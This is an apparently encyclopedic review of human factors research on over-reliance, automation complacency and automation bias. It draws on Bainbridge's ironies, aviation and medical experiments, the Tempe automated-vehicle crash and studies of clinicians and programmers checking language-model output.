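# Over-reliance, user adaptation and hidden decline in human–automation systems

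## The person, the machine and what gets measured

In a human–automation system, a machine does part of a task while a person supervises it, corrects its output or takes over when it fails. Examples include an airline crew and its autopilot, the operators of a chemical plant and its automatic controllers, and a doctor and the software that writes up the doctor's consultations. Human factors, the discipline that deals with these systems, has long studied how people change once the machine is in service. They check it less after it has worked well for a while, and they adjust their habits to suit it. They also correct its mistakes, often without telling anyone, so the person and machine together can keep producing good work while the machine gets worse.

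### A tool that drafts and a person who sends

Suppose patients at a clinic send questions through an online portal. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, drafts a reply. A clinician reads the draft, edits or discards it, and sends the answer. The clinic could keep three different things: the model's original draft, the clinician's changes, and the message the patient received.

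*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a trial with 100 clinicians working in Dutch, prints one such draft beside the reply that was sent. The patient had had norovirus, a stomach infection, and was about to send in a stool sample. According to the draft, the virus could survive in stool for up to three weeks, and the patient should send the sample after that. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy, advised waiting until four weeks after the virus, and explained what might follow if the result was high. The differences are partly in tone and partly in medical content. A reader can't tell from the two texts whether "three weeks" was a mistake or a looser form of the same advice.

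Four quantities describe the arrangement. The *machine error rate* is the share of drafts that are wrong before any person intervenes. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that the clinician notices and corrects. The *residual error rate* is the share of replies still wrong after correction. If we ignore any new mistakes the clinician adds while editing, it equals the machine error rate multiplied by the fraction of errors the clinician misses. *Correction effort* is the work of fixing or steering the system, which can be counted in edits, overrides, retries, takeovers or minutes.

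The first of these is surprisingly hard to infer from what clinicians do. In the Dutch trial they sent 919 messages over 16 weeks, starting from the draft in 58% of cases and from a blank reply in the rest. Only 43% of the replies that started from a draft kept more than a tenth of its text, which is about a quarter of all messages. The drafts may have been bad or too long, or typing may have been quicker. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes much the same pattern in other live pilots, where adoption was low and drafts almost always needed editing before sending. Researchers in that literature often measure the editing by edit distance, the number of changes it takes to turn one text into another, so a corrected dose and an added greeting can score the same.

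Surveying users has a different weakness, because they can report only the errors they notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, including 141 who use software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Of these users, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation, while 41% correct nearly all of the generated notes and 16% correct a tenth of them or less. A doctor who reads less closely finds fewer errors, which makes the tool look more accurate. The reported error figure therefore depends on both the machine's error rate and the doctors' catch rate, and does not measure either one alone.

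### What organisations record

Most organisations probably record only the final result systematically, though the evidence for this is indirect. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about deployed agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task over several steps. Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to validate the outputs. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known right answers on which to run the system by itself). Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B testing, which compares two versions on live users, so its results also reflect the users' own corrections.

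The teams most often measured productivity by total time to completion. That total includes the time clinicians spend correcting drafts, but also the model's running time and every other step in the process. A faster model could therefore offset slower checking and leave the total unchanged.

Some teams, however, sent low-confidence outputs to experts and also had people review a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which does show how the machine performs before its users correct its errors. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and warn against reading their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence, so "most organisations" is open to some doubt. Separating the person's contribution from the machine's is also still a research problem, and a clinic with a portal and a complaints inbox does not do it. *From Tasks to Turns* (2026) proposes measuring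 the human's share of joint work with an agent by continuing the work independently from neighbouring checkpoints under matched conditions, then comparing the quality of the finished task and the computation still needed to get there.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of how supervising automation affects the supervisor. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators, on the grounds that operators make errors. Bainbridge argued that automating around people may expand the problems with them instead of eliminating them.

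Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to automate the operator away. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. More importantly, designers can automate only what they can work out how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, which can be an arbitrary collection that no one planned as a job. One kind of task is checking that the automatic system is working, and the other is taking over or calling someone more experienced when it is not.

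Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So the plant needs an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the operator cannot check the controller's decisions one by one as they happen, because the company installed it to make them faster or better than the operator does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

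Operators need practice to take over from automation, but the automation has removed that practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots the target and oscillates around it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Under manual control, operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but someone summoned by an alarm has had no chance to do so. By then something has already gone wrong, and the job requires more skill than usual.

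Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on skills that their operators had built up under manual control, and that later generations could not be expected to have. She drew from this what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. An automatic controller holds a quantity steady by compensating for disturbances. If a component is slowly failing, the controller compensates more and the reading stays flat until the controller reaches its limit, when the trouble appears all at once. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". In the clinic, the clinician takes the controller's role by correcting faults in the drafts, so the quality of the replies that go out can stay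 steady even if the drafts get worse.

Bainbridge built her forty-year-old argument about process control from other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own, but the argument has lasted well. Strauch, in a later tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper by November 2016 and judged its problems still unresolved. He also cites an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which operators who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than operators who monitored an automated one. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

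These concerns apply only partly to the drafting tool. A clinician who handles every message is not passively monitoring a screen where little happens, and one who writes four in ten replies from scratch gets plenty of practice. Patients' questions also don't need answers within seconds, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. The impossible task seems to apply better, at least where a draft summarises a long medical record that the clinician has no time to read.

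*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the person in the loop. It argues that the discipline tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of its own remedies (training, procedures, design, automation) would work without people who adapt. The clinician's edits are an example of such adaptation. They protect patients, and a clinic should not discourage them, but they do create a measurement problem.

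### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Bainbridge described a predicament but did not name its varieties. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* supplied four terms that the field still uses. *Use* means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The term does not imply bad intent. It covers a clinician who sends drafts unread because the last two hundred were fine.

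*Disuse* is the neglect or under-use of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those alarms to designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the fault is. When a fault almost never occurs, most alarms from even a fairly accurate detector will be false, and people start to ignore them. *Abuse*, the fourth term, is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

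Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability warrants, so nobody can diagnose it by observing only the person. A clinician who sends 95% of a tool's drafts unchanged may be careless, or the tool may be excellent. To tell which is true, the clinic would need the tool's error rate, which it does not have.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a harried clinician might send a draft without much trusting it. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds this. They also describe poor *resolution*, where large differences in a system's capability produce only small differences in trust. Poor resolution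 may be more worrying than overtrust when a machine is in decline, because its drafts could get much worse before anyone felt inclined to read them more carefully.

Four related terms mean different things. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *User adaptation* is a change, for better or worse, in people's inputs, habits or level of care in response to how a system behaves. *Skill loss* is the decline in a person's ability to do a task unaided once a machine does it for them.

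### Would anyone notice?

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's language model releases an update that makes the drafts slightly less accurate. The clinicians catch most of the extra errors, as they did the earlier ones, and finish a little later in the evening. Patients receive replies as good as before, and complaints do not rise.

Practitioners who run such systems recognise the difficulty. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered practitioners' views at three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and reviewed 87 papers. The barriers they list include detecting falling performance and drift (a gradual shift in the data a system meets) and a shortage of reliable right answers to check outputs against. They also identify a gap in setting performance baselines, without which nobody can tell whether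 a system has got worse. One participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, and another wanted to know how to document the ways users change their behaviour after working with a system. Rao and colleagues class the first question as one about how the machine functions and the second as one about human factors. In the clinic the two are hard to separate because the clinicians' behaviour hides the decline, so the records might look the same even if the drafts had been getting worse since the spring.

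## Why people check reliable automation less

The clinicians in the example could make up for a worse model only because they kept reading the drafts closely. A long run of good drafts gives them less reason to read closely. Checking too little is called automation complacency, a term that comes from aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of incidents from US pilots and other aviation staff, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review of the research). That definition is partly about a state of mind, but the experiments measured only whether people notice when the machine has missed something.

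### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once. By hand, they kept a drifting marker on its target and managed the fuel in a set of tanks. They also monitored a panel of engine gauges, where an automatic routine detected and dealt with most malfunctions and they had to notice only the ones it missed.

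The experimenters varied the share of malfunctions that the automated routine caught. For some participants it stayed at either about 88% or about 56% through four 30-minute sessions. For the others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, the groups' detection rates differed. People with the variable routine detected about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for people with a constant routine.

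In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, with no marker to track and no fuel to manage. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. They had the same grounds for trusting the routine as participants in the first experiment, so trust alone cannot explain why failures were missed there. Missing them also depended on having other tasks to attend to.

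This study compared constant with changing reliability, so it does not simply show that people stop watching good automation. People in the constant condition were less alert, even though some of them had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Changes in the automation's behaviour seem to have kept the others alert. This matters for a machine in slow decline, because a drafting tool that gets slightly worse each month looks constant on any given day.

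The routine in these sessions failed repeatedly, whereas most commercial automation fails rarely. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People doing several tasks were more likely to miss that failure than people monitoring only the gauges, and more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. A single failure is closer to real conditions, but it yields only one hit or miss per person, so it gives little information about how an individual's catch rate changes over time.

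### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the studies that followed and built a model around attention. The model starts with complacency potential, their term for a person's tendency to check too little. This tendency depends on the person's attitudes to technology and past experience, and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. Whether it affects behaviour depends on the situation, above all on how many other tasks compete for attention. If it does, the person looks less at the raw information that would reveal a fault.

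When a person skips a check, usually nothing bad happens, because the machine was right. The model includes a feedback loop in which each unchecked success slightly raises the person's complacency potential and makes the next check less likely. In a second loop, a failure the person experiences lowers that potential again, but this rarely happens with reliable automation. The second loop also works only if the person finds out about the failure. A pilot usually does, but a clinician who sends a wrong reply may never learn that it was wrong.

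The review found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that "simple practice" does not overcome it. This is not very surprising under the model, since more hours with a reliable system mean more unchecked successes. The review also makes a stronger claim, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which people sometimes quote as though it covered complacency too. Telling a clinician to be careful may well achieve little, but the finding on practice does not rule out other kinds of training, such as training that includes failures.

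Incident reports also suggest that other tasks draw people's attention away from monitoring. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992. The most common reason for failing to monitor was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. The people reporting may have been more willing to admit distraction than over-reliance, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

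Personality seems to play some part, though how much is unclear. Gawron also reports an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates completed a questionnaire meant to measure complacency potential, then did much the same three tasks as in the 1993 study. High scorers monitored the automation worse, but they also did worse at tracking, which was manual. Complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday mental slips, such as missing road signs. The complacency questionnaire may therefore measure general inattentiveness as much as attitudes to automation.

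A rival explanation is that people have too little work rather than too much. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit a low workload. If automation leaves someone with little to do, they then have less attention available when it fails, even if they want to respond. The idea fits Bainbridge's operator, who goes from watching a quiet screen to handling an emergency. It fits the 1993 results less well, because the people with the least to do detected failures best. Half-hour sessions may be too short for the shrinkage to show, and both accounts could be true of different jobs. The competition account seems more relevant to a busy clinic, where a clinician with forty messages and a waiting room of patients has plenty to do.

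### When not checking is sensible

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that none of this shows anyone to be at fault. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A low detection rate therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, an experimenter would need to work out how often the person ought to look, given the odds of a failure and the consequences of looking or not looking, and then show that the person looked less often. Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the design of the system may be at fault. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them and gives an example of how loosely investigators can use the word. British rail investigators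 coded "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined back to 2005, a share so high that the label does not help much in telling cases apart.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) attempted the test Moray asked for. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, assigned a penalty to departures from it, and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the model's optimum. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. The optimal pattern of looking was also the same whatever the automation's reliability.

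A simple example shows what an optimal checking rate means and why it might not change with reliability. Suppose checking a draft takes one minute, fixing an error that gets through takes 100 minutes, and a check finds 90% of errors. If the machine's error rate is *e*, a check saves an average of 0.9 × 100 × *e* = 90*e* minutes. A check therefore saves more time than it takes only when *e* is above 1/90, or about 1.1%.

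| Machine error rate | Cost per draft, unchecked | Cost per draft, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 minutes | 1.01 minutes |
| 1% | 1 minute | 1.1 minutes |
| 2% | 2 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 5% | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The best policy is to check nothing below the threshold and everything above it. It is therefore the same for two machines on the same side of the threshold, even if one is several times better. The two gauge-monitoring routines of 1993, which missed between an eighth and nearly half of all malfunctions, would both be far above a threshold like this one, although the costs in a simulator are different.

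On these figures, a clinician whose tool gets 1% of its drafts wrong is right to stop checking, and is not complacent by Moray's standard. Suppose the supplier then changes the model and the error rate rises to 5%. Each unchecked draft now loses five minutes on average instead of one, and checking would reduce that to one and a half. But the clinician cannot discover this from the drafts without reading them for errors. A colleague who still checked everything would go from finding about one error per hundred drafts to finding four or five, while the clinician who stopped checking would find none before or after the change. That clinician can learn of the problem only from outside, through a complaint or a harmed patient, and many patients cannot tell that a reply is wrong.

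The decision to stop checking is rational, but the calculation behind it treats the error rate as known and fixed, and leaves out the value of a check as a source of information. Including some of that value changes the answer quite a lot near the threshold. At a 1% error rate, checking everything wastes only 0.1 minutes per draft, while at 5% it saves 3.5. So a clinician who thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that the rate has risen to 5% should go on checking. If the tool had started with an error rate of 0.1%, checking would waste 0.91 minutes per draft, and the chance of a rise to 5% would have to exceed about 20% to justify checking everything. The more reliable the tool has been, the more strongly a person must suspect a decline before full checking is worthwhile. Checking a small random sample takes much less time and would still reveal a rise eventually, but someone trying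 to get through an inbox has little reason to organise one.

People sometimes keep using automation even when it fails during use. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which participants could hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. The share of undergraduates using the aid did not drop after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

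### Paying people to look

The threshold also depends on whose time an error takes up. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 minutes are the clinician's, and the rest fall on the patient and other staff. A clinician who considered only their own time would then have a threshold of 1/(0.9 × 20), or about 5.6%, and would leave the drafts unchecked even at a 5% error rate. Vishnoi (2026) models this gap between the worker's interests and the institution's, and finds that tiny differences in workers' ability to verify can produce sharply different behaviour. The same happens in the clinic example when all 100 minutes are counted. A clinician who catches 90% of errors should check whenever the error rate is above 1.1%, but one who catches 70% should check only above 1.4%, so at a rate of 1.25% the first reads every draft and the second reads none.

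An employer can try to get reviewers to check more carefully by paying them for it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this gets more expensive as the machine improves, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. If the employer cannot see how carefully a reviewer checks, and instead pays a reward for each item that turns out correct, careful checking raises the reviewer's pay only on items the machine got wrong. If a reviewer needs $1 to make up for the effort of a check, and a check finds 90% of errors, the reward per correct item has to be at least $22 when the machine's error rate is 5%, $111 when it is 1% and over $1,100 when it is 0.1%. The employer also pays this reward on nearly every item, because nearly every item is correct even without a check.

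In its summary of the research for managers, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says a rational firm might respond by delaying adoption, running the AI without a reviewer and accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged. It also recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. That advice seems sound, though a language model's errors are often hard to predict.

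Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. With these simple rewards, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one over the machine error rate. Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because machine errors are as rare in a random sample as in the rest of the work. More elaborate rules that depend only on accuracy, such as a bonus for a very high overall score, do not solve it either, but Yin and colleagues' minimum payment for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk then grows only with the logarithm of one over the error rate. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the minimum rises tenfold for simple rewards and by half for elaborate rules. Both are lower bounds, so the true payments could be higher, but the paradox may be much milder than the simple version suggests.

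One proposed solution is to reward reviewers for catching deliberate errors rather than for accuracy on ordinary items. The employer makes the machine's output wrong in a small share of cases and pays a bonus when the reviewer corrects one. The reviewer's incentive to check then depends on how common these seeded errors are and how large the bonus is, not on the machine's own error rate. This works only if reviewers cannot tell the seeded errors from natural ones.

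It is doubtful how far these models apply to clinics. They describe rational people who care only about pay and effort, and in the version by Yin and colleagues the payment can never fall below zero, which rules out fines. At a 1% error rate, a $111 fine for each missed error would give reviewers as strong an incentive as the reward, but a careful reviewer would pay it on only one item in a thousand. For a doctor, the risk of being sued or losing a licence is more like the fine than the reward. Many clinicians presumably also read drafts carefully because they care about the patient. The argument is probably strongest for people who label data or moderate content at piece rates, where little except pay rewards careful work.

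Yin and colleagues also assume that the reviewer knows the machine's error rate. If reviewers always did, they would check more when the rate rose, because checking would be more rewarding, and this would partly offset the rise. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) drops this assumption and studies workers who misjudge what the AI can do. Whether a better AI improves the joint result then depends on how workers' beliefs affect their effort. For example, a clinician may still believe last year's error rate, and rewarding them for accuracy will not make them aware that it has changed.

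### Handing over more of the task

Designers choose how much of the work to automate, which researchers call the degree of automation. At a low degree, a clinic's software might only highlight relevant passages in a patient's record. At a higher degree, it might draft a reply to the patient, and at a still higher one, send the reply unless the clinician objects within an hour.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses seemed most likely once the automation went beyond gathering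 and analysing information and began to select the action. For the clinic, this would suggest that moving from highlighting a record to drafting the answer matters more than most software upgrades.

Jamieson and Skraaning disputed whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Many experiments of this kind use students, simple tasks and brief training. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported on licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room and did not find the trade-offs expected from the meta-analysis. Trained crews have procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge of the plant, any of which might protect them from these trade-offs.

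Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails, because the operators had not faced such failures. The objection seems fair and leaves the dispute open. The meta-analysis covers automation failures, but mostly in simple settings, while the control-room study used a realistic setting and did not include them. A clinic probably falls somewhere between these settings, because clinicians are experts but usually read drafts quickly and alone rather than with a crew.

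### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

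The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not correctly predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second after it detected a dangerous situation, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

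During the trip, the operator had repeatedly looked down towards a mobile phone that was streaming a television show. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen it. It named the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by the phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their automation complacency.

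By Moray's standard this was a real lapse. Looking at the road took the operator almost no effort and a missed error could kill someone, so watching the road was worthwhile even if errors were very rare. Complacency may not be the right word for watching television at work against company rules, and the board's statement of probable cause puts the distraction first. But few people would stream a show while steering a car themselves at 40 miles an hour. The automation made it possible, and a long series of uneventful trips may have made it feel safe. Those trips were also poor evidence of how the system would handle a pedestrian in the middle of a dark road, because it could drive for weeks without meeting one.

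Uber had also made it harder for operators to keep checking. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. A camera recorded the operator's face, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per vehicle and installed a system that detects an inattentive operator in real time.

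## Why people accept wrong output

The operator in Tempe missed the danger because she was looking at a phone. People also accept a machine's errors while looking directly at its output, sometimes with the evidence against it on the same screen. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), described this bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people take the output as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey's model explains both by where people direct their attention.

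It takes two forms. A *commission error* is following wrong output, either without checking other information or in spite of it. An *omission error* is missing something the machine did not flag. A clinician makes a commission error by sending an automated draft that recommends ibuprofen to a patient whose record lists kidney disease. If the software usually highlights urgent messages, and the clinician leaves one about chest pain until evening because it has no highlight, that is an omission error. It is harder to catch because the screen contains no wrong statement to question.

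### Pilots and students with a fallible aid

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real engine fire, then triggered a false fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They already knew the rule, so teaching it again would probably not have helped much.

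In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their over-reliance on automation. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of the experiment did double-check the automation more, though they may simply have been more careful people.

A pilot may also shut down an engine because acting feels safer than waiting, whatever the source of the warning. To isolate the effect of an automated aid, an experimenter needs a second group that does the same task without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Mosier's group, describes such an experiment with 80 students. In a flight simulation, the students tracked a target and watched gauges, as in the 1993 complacency experiments, and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half also had an aid that displayed prompts about what to do. The experimenters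 told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The table shows average correct responses over 100 events. Skitka reports most of the figures, and the rest follow by subtraction. For events without a prompt, any response counted as correct.

| What the aid displayed | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
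| No prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| A wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid displayed nothing, people who had it missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for people who had never had one. People with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid still raised the overall score, even though people became much worse at catching problems themselves. They gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was not. This benefit would disappear if the aid erred on about 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming people followed it just as readily and its errors were split evenly between missed prompts and wrong ones.

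These students underestimated the aid. It alerted them correctly to 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map, which suggests that they had handed that job to the aid without thinking especially highly of it.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka's group tried several remedies. Some students worked with a co-pilot who helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" with every prompt, and some were told that they must verify. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Explaining the two errors during training reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This qualifies the claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, since cutting commission errors by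 a third is useful even though it falls well short of prevention. The result for pairs is perhaps more worrying, because organisations often add a second reviewer assuming that two people will catch more errors than one.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Students earning course credit have little at stake and no expertise in flying. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

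The doctors who received wrong advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages may understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who reads it, because half of their recommendations were sound and, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted the model. But the study had no group without the model, so some of the gap may come from good advice raising the other group's scores, and automation bias may not explain all of it.

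In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out another limit of the trial. Every doctor had taken the training, so the results show that it did not make them immune, but not how much it helped.

Other studies in the review separate the two kinds of error. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise gave some protection against commission errors, but these readers still misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. A smaller study measured omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers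 found a median of 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI that had failed to flag them. Both studies included far more AI errors than a real screening service would meet, so they show that the effect exists but not how often it harms patients.

Much of what people call automation bias may be a general difficulty in judging advice. Skitka concluded that the bias is unique to automated settings, but her comparison group received no advice, so the experiment could not test whether advice from a machine affects people differently from advice from a person. Sánchez cites a study in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

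Sánchez describes a trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 barely changed diagnostic scores (76% with it and 74% without), although the model scored 92% by itself. Sánchez suggests that a fluent diagnosis is hard to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. If so, doctors will accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice because they cannot easily tell the two apart. The trial did not test this explanation, but it seems more plausible than simple gullibility.

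Timing may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A tool that drafts replies to patients normally has a draft ready before the clinician has thought about the question.

A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), again put errors into three of six recommendations. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings direct attention to the cases that need it, which is an advantage over telling people to be careful every time. But the doctors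 then depend on the other models, which may spot deliberate errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

### A coding agent with silent defects

These trials mostly recorded people's answers and little of what they did before accepting the advice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded both. They had 36 people, most with intermediate Python skills, complete six short tasks with a coding agent that wrote its changes directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code also had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

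In each round of three tasks, the researchers had the agent produce one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly. A silent defect is an error that passes the visible checks and gives the user no warning. The visible failure did not pass the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

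The Billing task was to total each member's charges and subtract their refunds. The code with the silent defect ignored the refunds. Rerunning the task's example would not necessarily reveal this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The feedback between rounds may explain some of the improvement. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Programmers at work rarely get a report on their hidden mistakes after three tasks, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. However,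 people might be more careful when the stakes are real, and one participant said these tasks did not seem worth much effort.

Almost everyone did at least some checking. The researchers traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks that had a usable result.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
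| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
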